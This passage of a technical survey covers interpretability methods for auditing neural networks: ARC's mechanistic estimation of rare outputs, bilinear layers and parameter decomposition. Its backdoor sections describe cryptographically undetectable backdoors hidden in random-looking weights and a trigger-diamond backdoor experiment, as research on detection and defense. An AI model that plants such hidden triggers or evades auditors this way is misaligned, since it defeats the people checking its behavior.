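ARC nevertheless expects such estimates to be possible for every network, a conjecture that its *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. Sampling a network *N* times gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *N*. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation of the network, does at least as well with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and ARC does not expect people to be able to understand it.

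"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a working rule against ever assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must give 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, unless it finds a reason in the network's structure for the other outputs to be 1 as well.

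The argument for the conjecture is that any difference too large to be chance must have a cause. If a network outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a rough analysis predicts 50%, perhaps two of its parts share an input, and an explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the input bits matter, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations directly. This argument is an intuition, not a proof. The conjecture is also bold, since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

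The conjecture matters for safety because an analyst could use a network's structure to estimate the probability of events too rare to sample. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each holding on one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. ARC points out that an analyst could get this figure by estimating each condition separately, with about 3 million samples in total, whereas sampling the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, and an analyst who missed that correlation would underestimate it by a factor of a trillion.

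### Estimates for random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is the method mentioned in the first section, which passes a probability distribution through the layers of a network with random weights. For example, suppose a hidden unit multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the unit then applies a ReLU, its average output can be calculated without running the unit, and is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

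In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, and the units are correlated. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues track this with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

For a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method can provably be faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLUs. With 256 units per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 times for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

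The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. Drawing that many samples is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic method had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, about 1 in 570,000, and it still beat the alternatives for events up to nearly 10,000 times rarer.

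Deep networks remain a problem for ARC's method. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) announced a contest to improve it. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best entries in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, tended to be variations of sampling. The organizers then switched to wider networks with 16 layers to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

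In *predicting a network without running* (2026), the contestant jamesrahenry describes a team that tested the limits of the formulas by replacing every approximation with its true value. This version would still have placed only about fifth. Another team saved computation by ignoring hidden units that were rarely active. Units active on about one input in a thousand strongly affected later layers, and ignoring slightly too many of them doubled the error. Rare activity can therefore matter even when the network is random and only an average is being predicted.

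### What training adds

ARC's method starts from a normal distribution and tracks the simplest departures from it, which are usually the largest in a random network. Training can make particular complicated departures much more important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice about which ones matter and to update that advice after every training step. It has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several other problems, such as random logical formulas, but none of them has learned parameters.

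This plan needs more than the finished weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues think that estimates for trained networks will probably require a record of the training process. An outside analyst with only the finished weights might therefore be unable to use the method. The estimator also needs a description of the input distribution, and the requests people send to a chatbot have no formula like the one for a normal distribution. Winer adds that a mathematical definition of good behavior is also missing, which is the specification problem again.

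Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's work on estimating the probability of rare outputs in small trained language models. Methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling. The most accurate ones searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrected for the bias this introduced, so they still depended on running the model.

A recent negative result has made the theory harder to state precisely. ARC had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a purely mathematical test, that the estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports a counterexample showing that this is not always possible. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and the researchers verified it with proof-checking software. The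 original conjecture, which only requires the estimator to match sampling, remains open.

### Backdoors that look like random weights

Some rare behavior may be infeasible to find even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden change that lets an attacker control a network's answer by adding a secret trigger to the input. The paper gives two kinds of construction, with different guarantees.

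The first backdoor works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only run the network can feasibly find an input on which the backdoor changes the answer. This guarantee does not cover someone who reads the weights, since they might notice the signature check.

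The second holds even against an analyst who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, in which the hidden weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Weights can therefore pass every feasible test for randomness and still contain a backdoor. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to dismiss a remainder because it looks like noise.

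These results require a deliberate attacker, and the second does not apply to networks in which training adjusts every layer. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors by accident. The second attack would also fail if someone trustworthy chose the random weights, which is another reason to seek access to the training process.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, examines when defense against backdoors is possible. An attacker changes a function's output on a trigger input while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input and has to decide whether the input is the trigger, but does not have to find the backdoor in advance. The trigger is random, so the attacker cannot choose one that is especially easy to hide.

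"Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation" proves that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently from examples, a defender can also efficiently recognize the triggers that activate backdoors in those functions. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, recognizing triggers is easier than learning. But for general circuits of reasonable size, which neural networks can imitate, no efficient defense exists if a strong form of program obfuscation is possible. This obfuscation would scramble programs so that nobody could feasibly tell apart two that do the same thing, and most cryptographers believe it exists. If it does, reading the weights cannot be an efficient way to recognize triggers in every possible network. It could still work for the networks that training produces if their structure is closer to a decision tree than to an obfuscated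 program, but nobody yet knows whether it is.

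## Bilinear layers: features computed from the weights

Developers can also choose an architecture whose weights are easier to read. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs instead of applying a ReLU to one. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers and small language models with such layers, and calculated from the weights which input patterns raise or lower each output. The calculation requires no inputs, but they often used data to choose which outputs to study and to judge which patterns matter.

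### Replacing the ReLU with a product

A ReLU unit's response to one input depends on all the others. Raising an input changes the unit's activation in proportion to the weight while the unit is on, and has no effect while it is off. A layer of 512 units has up to 2⁵¹² combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own formula for the layer's output. An analyst can multiply out the weights for one combination but not for all of them at once.

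A bilinear unit has one formula for every input. Suppose a unit with inputs *x* and *y* computes (*x* + 2*y*)(2*x* + *y*), which multiplies out to 2*x*² + 5*xy* + 2*y*². An interaction matrix lists these coefficients, with the 5 split evenly between *xy* and *yx*:

| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 | 2.5 |
| *y* | 2.5 | 2 |

To study a whole layer, the analyst chooses an output, such as the logit for the digit 3, multiplies each hidden unit's matrix by that unit's weight on the output, and adds up the results. The output is exactly **x**ᵀQ**x**, where Q is the summed matrix and **x** is the list of inputs.

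Eigenvectors, which Elhage and colleagues used to test attention heads for copying, simplify this further. Because Q is symmetric, its eigenvectors **v**ᵢ are at right angles to each other, and the output is a sum of separate terms:

output = λ₁(**v**₁ · **x**)² + λ₂(**v**₂ · **x**)² + …

Each term measures how well the input matches one pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by the eigenvalue λ. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5, and the output is 2.25(*x* + *y*)² − 0.25(*x* − *y*)². For *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, this gives 56.25 − 0.25 = 56, the same as multiplying 7 by 8. The first term alone gives 56.25, which is off by less than half a percent. If most eigenvalues are close to zero, an analyst may be able to describe a large layer with a few patterns.

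### Digits, clothes and a hidden rule

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits from MNIST and pictures of clothing. They calculated the eigenvectors for each class and traced them back through the embedding to the pixels, so each eigenvector could be viewed as an image.

Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two leading positive patterns matched the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Negative patterns, such as a curve in the top right, counted as evidence against a 5. Many of the clothing patterns detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy.

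The leading patterns were also similar in networks trained from different random starts. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.8 and 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues then used the weights to make a network misclassify images. From the leading eigenvectors for the digit 3, they calculated masks, each designed to activate one eigenvector and not the others. Adding a mask to the test images lowered accuracy much more than adding a scrambled copy of it, and the network mistook more of the images for 3s. They calculated the masks without running the network, but had to run it to measure the masks' effect. These results are better evidence than the pictures alone that the network uses these patterns.

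Another test used a puzzle by Stephen Casper, who had trained a network to sort MNIST images into two groups and challenged others to work out the rule. The network had learned to label an image "true" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* (Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, 2023) found the rule, but according to Pearce and colleagues, the solution required several methods, the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

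Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule and analyzed the difference between its two logits. They found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture. The picture's negative also counts because the match is squared, so a strong mismatch gives as large a value as a strong match.

The comparison with the earlier solution is uneven. The method does not work on Casper's network, which is not bilinear. The rule also suits a bilinear network unusually well, because a single squared term can compute it. Pearce and colleagues also knew the answer before they looked. A blind test with several rules would be more convincing.

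### What the analysts knew besides the weights

For the image classifiers, the analysts needed to know only which logit stands for which class and which input stands for which pixel.

Interpreting the eigenvectors by eye is less reliable. In "Weight-based Decomposition", the three images that most strongly activated the leading positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The researchers expect a negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this effect. A label for one eigenvector can therefore mislead when another usually cancels its effect, even though the sum of all the terms is exact.

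When the meaningful outputs are unknown, an analyst can also compute the most important output directions from the weights. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier. The most important direction roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from the digit 5, which has a prominent horizontal line. Less important directions were harder to describe.

The problem is worse in the middle of a larger network, where no designer has assigned meanings to the outputs. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, studied a bilinear agent that searches mazes for cheese. To find a direction that represents cheese in one place, they ran the agent on 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without any, and trained a simple classifier on the activations. They then used the weights to work out how an earlier layer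 produces that direction. They report significant difficulty interpreting the agent's parts without data.

### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues had the same problem with language models. They replaced the MLP layers of several transformers with bilinear ones and used sparse autoencoders, trained on recorded activations, to find features for the layers' inputs and outputs. They could then read from the weights how the input features combine to produce each output feature.

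The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. One output feature activates on words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It depends on two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one that favors negative words such as "bad". Neither has much effect alone, but the weights give their product a large positive coefficient.

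Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. A simpler case, the product *xy*, shows why they come as a pair. It equals ¼(*x* + *y*)² − ¼(*x* − *y*)², so the two terms cancel if either input is 0. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The circuit similarly responds to the combination of negation and sentiment.

An approximation using only these two eigenvectors correlated at 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active. The two patterns capture much, but far from all, of the computation. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge cherry-picking this circuit.

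They also tested many other features, in this model and in two larger ones with 162 million and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors most features exceeded 0.75. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs.

The results also depended heavily on the autoencoder. In a separate experiment on one layer of the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders for different lengths of time:

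| Training time (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The language model's weights were the same in all five cases, but how simple the layer looked depended on which features the researchers examined. There was little sign of this difference in the reconstruction error. An analyst could not have obtained these features from the language model's weights alone, even if, on a hopeful reading, better features reveal a simplicity that was there all along.

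### Large eigenvalues that never matter

An eigenvalue measures how strongly a layer would respond to a pattern, whether or not the pattern ever occurs. A term's average contribution to the output is:

eigenvalue × average of (**v** · **x**)² over the input distribution

In the worked example, suppose *y* always equals −*x* in real data. The term 2.25(*x* + *y*)² is then always 0, although its eigenvalue is nine times as large as the other. The output comes entirely from −0.25(*x* − *y*)², the term that seemed negligible for the input 3, 2. The weights are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which term is more important.

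This happens in real networks too. When digit classifiers are trained without added noise, their leading eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image. Those pixels are rarely on, so the weights seldom affect ordinary digits. But when Pearce and colleagues restricted a mask to edge pixels that are on in less than 1% of images, it still caused many errors. An analyst who ranked patterns by their average contribution could discard the weights that make the network vulnerable.

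The opposite approach is to bound the error for every possible input. Discarding terms changes the output by at most the largest discarded eigenvalue, in absolute value, times the squared length of the input. In the example, discarding the smaller term changes the output for (3, −3) by 9, exactly the limit of 0.5 × 18. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such bounds could one day support safety guarantees. But like the compact proofs, they would have to allow for the worst case across many layers.

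### Deeper networks and ordinary MLPs

Stacking bilinear layers makes the analysis much harder. One can decompose the last layer, treat each of its eigenvectors as an output of the previous layer, and repeat. With 300 eigenvectors per layer, this gives 90,000 patterns per digit for two layers and 27 million for three.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this explosion in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* by ranking the directions at each layer according to their effect on the whole network's function. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, they could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy. The first two layers were nearly linear, so they could trace patterns back to the pixels. A ReLU network of the same depth was slightly more accurate, at 87.3% against 85.4%. Their ranking uses only the weights, and they describe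 adding data statistics as ongoing work.

Another approach keeps the ordinary MLP and approximates it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the linear or quadratic function that approximates an MLP layer with the smallest average error over an input distribution, which they assume is normal or a mixture of normal distributions. For a digit classifier, a quadratic function explained more than 95% of the variance in the outputs. They also used the linear version to find ten directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. Removing four from every image cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although people could still read the digits.

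The approximation therefore captured something the real network uses. But a different input distribution would give a different approximation, and the 5% of the variance it missed could include rare behavior. In large layers, the method also becomes impractical beyond quadratic functions.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare the functions that bilinear networks compute rather than interpret them. From the weights, they calculate a score for how similar two networks' outputs would be on average over normally distributed inputs. If the score is exactly 1, the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive constant factor. The method needs no dataset, but scores below 1 depend on the assumed input distribution.

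They tested it on a backdoor. They trained a house-number classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9, which worked 96% of the time. They then measured how clearly each method separated copies of the network saved before and after this training. A larger gap means a clearer separation:

| What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Individual weights | 0.15 |
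| Functions, calculated from the weights | 0.24 |
| Functions, for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison works best but requires knowing the trigger. The calculation from the weights detected the change without that knowledge and showed that the digit 9 was affected. But it did not identify the diamond, and it needed copies of the network from before the attack, which an auditor who receives only the finished network would not have.

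### Use in frontier models

There is no sign that frontier models use purely bilinear layers. Many models use a similar layer, the gated linear unit, which also multiplies two weighted sums but first passes one of them through a non-linear function. Pearce and colleagues describe one version, SwiGLU, as prevalent in competitive models. The extra function prevents the exact analysis. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes most state-of-the-art architectures.

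Replacing gated units with bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only modestly at small scale. In Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), a bilinear version scored 73.81 on a set of language tasks, against 73.95 for a standard gated unit. Pearce and colleagues found that small models with SwiGLU needed 6% less data than bilinear ones to reach the same loss, but performed about equally for the same training time.

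Most of these transformers still use softmax attention, which also prevents a full analysis. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, replaced both parts in models with about 500 million parameters, using the product of two attention patterns instead of softmax. These models needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs's overall estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention, and nobody has established how the comparison changes at frontier scale. Riggs doubts that developers would adopt the design if the penalty grew to something like 50%.

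Developers might also convert existing models. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the extra function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on another 400 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same training without the change. As with networks fine-tuned to make proofs easier, an analysis of the converted model would not automatically apply to the original.

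For models that nobody has converted, researchers can still use bilinear tools on recorded activations. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained bilinear autoencoders on activations from the language model Qwen 3.5. They could then calculate the shape of each feature from the autoencoder's weights, which are separate from Qwen's.

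## Parameter decomposition of a small language model

Parameter decomposition splits up a network's weights, whereas the language-model features that Pearce and colleagues used came from splitting up activations. It works on ordinary MLP and attention layers. It writes the weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. If each part does a single job, researchers can study the parts one at a time and then combine the results. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies the idea to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

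Its 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the third in a line that Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trace back to early 2025. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every part as large as the network itself, which took a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition, later that year, used much smaller parts and tested them with random ablations. Both worked mainly on toy networks. VPD adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

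### Two ways to divide a matrix

The parts in VPD are rank-one matrices, each of which reads one quantity from the input and writes multiples of it in one direction. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix can be divided by columns into a part with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) and a part with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). It can also be divided into a part with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which reads the sum of the two inputs, and a part with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which reads their difference. Each pair adds up to the original matrix.

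| Division | Part | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By columns | Reads the first input | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| By columns | Reads the second input | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Sum and difference | Reads the sum | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Sum and difference | Reads the difference | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The input (1, 0) needs only one part if the matrix is divided by columns, but both parts under the other division. The reverse is true for (1, 1). Which division is simpler therefore depends on which inputs occur, and that cannot be determined from the matrix.

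### How VPD chooses the parts

The model has 24 weight matrices outside its embedding, with 28 million weights in total. VPD divides them as follows.

1. It writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder, which makes the sum exact. A penalty keeps the remainder small. The researchers allowed 38,912 parts in all.
2. A second network reads the model's activations and predicts how important each part is at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed).
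3. VPD ablates the parts that this network considers unimportant. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while a part with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. VPD picks some of these numbers at random. It finds others with an adversarial search, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that changes the model's output most.
4. It compares the next-token probabilities of the ablated model with those of the original, and adjusts both the parts and the second network to bring them closer. Other penalties favor low importance scores and discourage parts that are important very often, since such a part may be doing two unrelated jobs.

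The researchers repeated this for 400,000 steps on text from the Pile, the same collection they had used to train the model. The steps covered about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. The published dimensions of the second network, which predicts which parts of the 28-million-weight model matter, imply that it has more than 500 million weights.

A bad division can pass the easier test of removing all the unimportant parts at once and checking that the output stays the same. Suppose we add two parts to the column division above, one with a 5 in the top left corner and one with a −5. The sum is unchanged. For the input (1, 0), removing both new parts leaves the correct output (3, 1), but removing only the negative one gives (8, 1). A more extreme trick is to make a separate part for every text in the dataset, each tuned to give the right output on that text,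 plus one last part that corrects the sum. This would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Requiring the output to stay the same under any combination of ablations rules out both tricks.

### How much the parts reproduce

Of the 38,912 parts, about 10,000 ended up in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the parts alone. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

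| What the model keeps | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 parts together perform noticeably worse than the original model, at about the level it had reached an eighth of the way through training. The decomposition leaves most of what the model learned after that point in the residual error.

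The gap is bigger under adversarial search. The researchers measured the change in the output with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore wrecks the model.

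A good division may not need to withstand every such search. Suppose 100 unused parts each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, so that together they cancel. Switching each one on or off at random typically changes the output by about 0.5, but a search that keeps only the positive ones changes it by 5. The researchers still want to count these parts as unimportant. To make such noise harder to exploit, they evaluate the division with the same ablation choices for every text in a batch. They acknowledge that they don't know how much robustness is enough.

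There is some evidence that the parts reflect something in the model and not just the method's settings. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), while methods that decompose activations used nearly all the features they were given. But the parts themselves are less stable than their number. Vigouroux and Sharkey quote a comparison of VPD runs from different random starts, in which the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

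### Pronouns and closing brackets

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that would preserve this prediction, and traced how strongly each part influenced the others. They found two main routes. In one, the last attention layer carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost". In the other, an MLP layer responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing one attention part from the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

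The number of parts needed depended heavily on the test. When the researchers removed everything else, six parts were enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But when the adversarial search chose which of the other parts to leave in, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set chosen to withstand the search had 150 parts and still gave "her" a probability of only 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they leave out whatever the model uses to limit competing predictions.

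The second case study is more convincing because the researchers could compare both tests with the original model. After "< u , v" the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts in the last two MLP layers reduced this to 0.046, and the model shifted toward other closing symbols, as if it still registered an open bracket but not which kind. The researchers then removed the parts through which the second attention layer writes its results:

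| Where they removed the parts | Probability of ">" afterward |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| 158-part set, with everything else removed | about 1 |
| 158-part set, with adversarial ablation | 0.021 |

This attention layer appeared irrelevant in the ordinary test, although the original model plainly depends on it. The adversarial test gave nearly the right answer. Many other methods for finding circuits use only the ordinary kind of test, so their results may be wrong in the same way.

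Even the larger sets are incomplete. They record how strongly one part influences another on a single prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from that information alone.

### Attention behavior spread over several heads

A part can span several attention heads, which makes it suited to describing behavior that no single head carries out. None of the query or key parts in the second attention layer was confined to one of its six heads. The researchers used two measures to find which parts work together. Let **v** be the direction a part reads and **u** the direction it writes, with q for a query part and k for a key part. As before, **x**_d and **x**_s are the lists for the destination and source tokens. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens.

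- static strength = |**v**_q| |**v**_k| (**u**_q · R**u**_k)
- data-dependent strength = (**v**_q · **x**_d)(**v**_k · **x**_s)(**u**_q · R**u**_k)

The first measure is how strongly two parts could interact at a given distance, and the second is how much they add to the attention score on a particular text. For example, suppose both reading directions have length 1 and **u**_q · R**u**_k is 2 for neighboring tokens, so the static strength is 2. If the two parts read 3 and 0.5 from the tokens, they add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score, but if the key part reads 0, they add nothing. A large static strength, like a large eigenvalue in a bilinear layer, may therefore never matter in practice.

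Once the parts are known, the static measure comes almost entirely from the weights. The weights don't determine its sign, because reversing both directions of a part leaves the part's matrix unchanged. The researchers instead took the sign from the part's average activation on text where the part was important.

The weights suggested that one pair of parts together directs attention to recent tokens, because the pair had a high static strength at short distances in several heads. Both parts were important on more than 96% of tokens. The researchers confirmed the hypothesis by running the model with the query part ablated. Attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them, while ablating other query parts had no visible effect.

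Another query part is active on most verbs like "is" and "seems", but usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there". The static measure showed that this part interacts mainly with two key parts that respond to those words, which explains the pattern. The data-dependent measure then showed that the mechanism is flawed, because the verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

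### Editing a part by hand

Six parts in the third MLP layer respond mostly to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers edited one part so that the direction it writes raises the logit for "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o".

They compared the hand edit with a standard form of fine-tuning, measuring how reliably each method produced the "o" and how much it disturbed other predictions. Fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning was still better for the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but worse on text in general. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to it. The edit shows that the part does roughly what its label suggests.

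### Where the data enters

VPD needs more than the weights to divide them into pieces, because many divisions add up to the same matrices, as in the two-by-two example. It selects one by comparing the outputs of the ablated and original models on billions of tokens. The division is therefore fitted to the model's behavior, although the comparison does not test how well the model performs, since it does not check whether the outputs are correct.

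The account therefore depends on behavior to find, check and name the parts. The reconstruction scores used for checking are computed on text. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the labels after seeing up to 30 passages in which each part was important, along with statistics on the surrounding tokens. The only property that holds for every possible input is that the parts and the remainder add up to the original weights, which would also be true of a useless division.

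This matters for behavior that the text never triggers. If the number 999 never appeared in the data, the extra unit in the altered miniature would never affect an output. Its weights would still be part of the sum, but nothing in the training would separate them from the rest.

VPD's adversarial search covers combinations of ablations that random choice would almost never produce, and the closing-bracket experiment shows that it catches real mistakes. It also gives some reason to expect the parts to stay meaningful on new text, since a part must not interfere on the many inputs where it is supposedly unimportant. But the search varies only the ablations, and the inputs still come from the Pile. It is also not a proof, and its results get much worse when it runs for longer. The search therefore supports trusting the division on text like the training text, but gives little evidence about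 a rare trigger.

VPD would also have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token, as one of the researchers accepts in a discussion under *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the post that announced the method. It might therefore have trouble isolating the weights behind an aim that a system pursued all the time.

### Decomposing only what matters for chosen text

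The announcement describes parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. The two successors published since then work on larger models by loosening the requirements on the decomposition.

Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the weights that a model uses on text they choose. On this target text, a small number of parts must reproduce the model's output while the search ablates the rest of the weights. On ordinary background text, the rest stays fully switched on, so it contains everything that the target text does not need. For CSS, the code that styles web pages, the method used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 parts in the same four-layer model. Those parts alone stayed fairly close to the original model on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but their predictions failed on every other language tested.

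They then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embedding. The model had memorized two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the method found 248 parts for them. Ablating the parts specific to "np" or "pd" removed that completion and left other text almost unchanged. In a stricter test, they swapped the writing directions within two pairs of parts, and the model began to complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". The parts had not been trained for such a swap, so its success is good evidence that they store these associations. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that short memorized phrases are an easy target.

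They also ran the decomposition without any background text. The resulting parts reproduced the two completions as required, but ablating them badly disrupted the model on ordinary text. Two prompts constrain the weights only in the directions those prompts use, so the rest of each part is arbitrary. Adding the background text fixes this, but it makes the result depend on two datasets instead of one. An analyst must also supply examples of the behavior in advance, which is impossible for a behavior nobody has seen.

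### Billions of parameters, one matrix at a time

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single matrices in two much larger models, Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters) and Qwen-3-8B (about eight billion). They first tried VPD. To test whether its parts had coherent meanings, they gave a language model four passages that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It chose correctly 20% of the time for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

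This counts against the claim that VPD is ready for larger models, though not decisively. Cao and colleagues used the same strength for the main sparsity penalty on all three models they tested, and VPD's developers describe that setting as one of the most sensitive. But adjusting it automatically did not help.

Their own method ties each part to a feature of the activations, much like a sparse autoencoder's features, and switches the part on exactly when that feature is active. It trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own outputs on recorded activations, rather than the model's final outputs. The success rate in the odd-one-out test rose to 62% on Gemma and 57% on Qwen. Deleting selected parts from Qwen's weights was also 6.7 times as selective for the intended feature as deleting random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

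GPT-2 small is the only whole model that Cao and colleagues have decomposed. They divided all 72 of its matrices into 442,368 parts and recovered much of a known circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one pair of query and key parts from the weights largely suppressed a step in that circuit.

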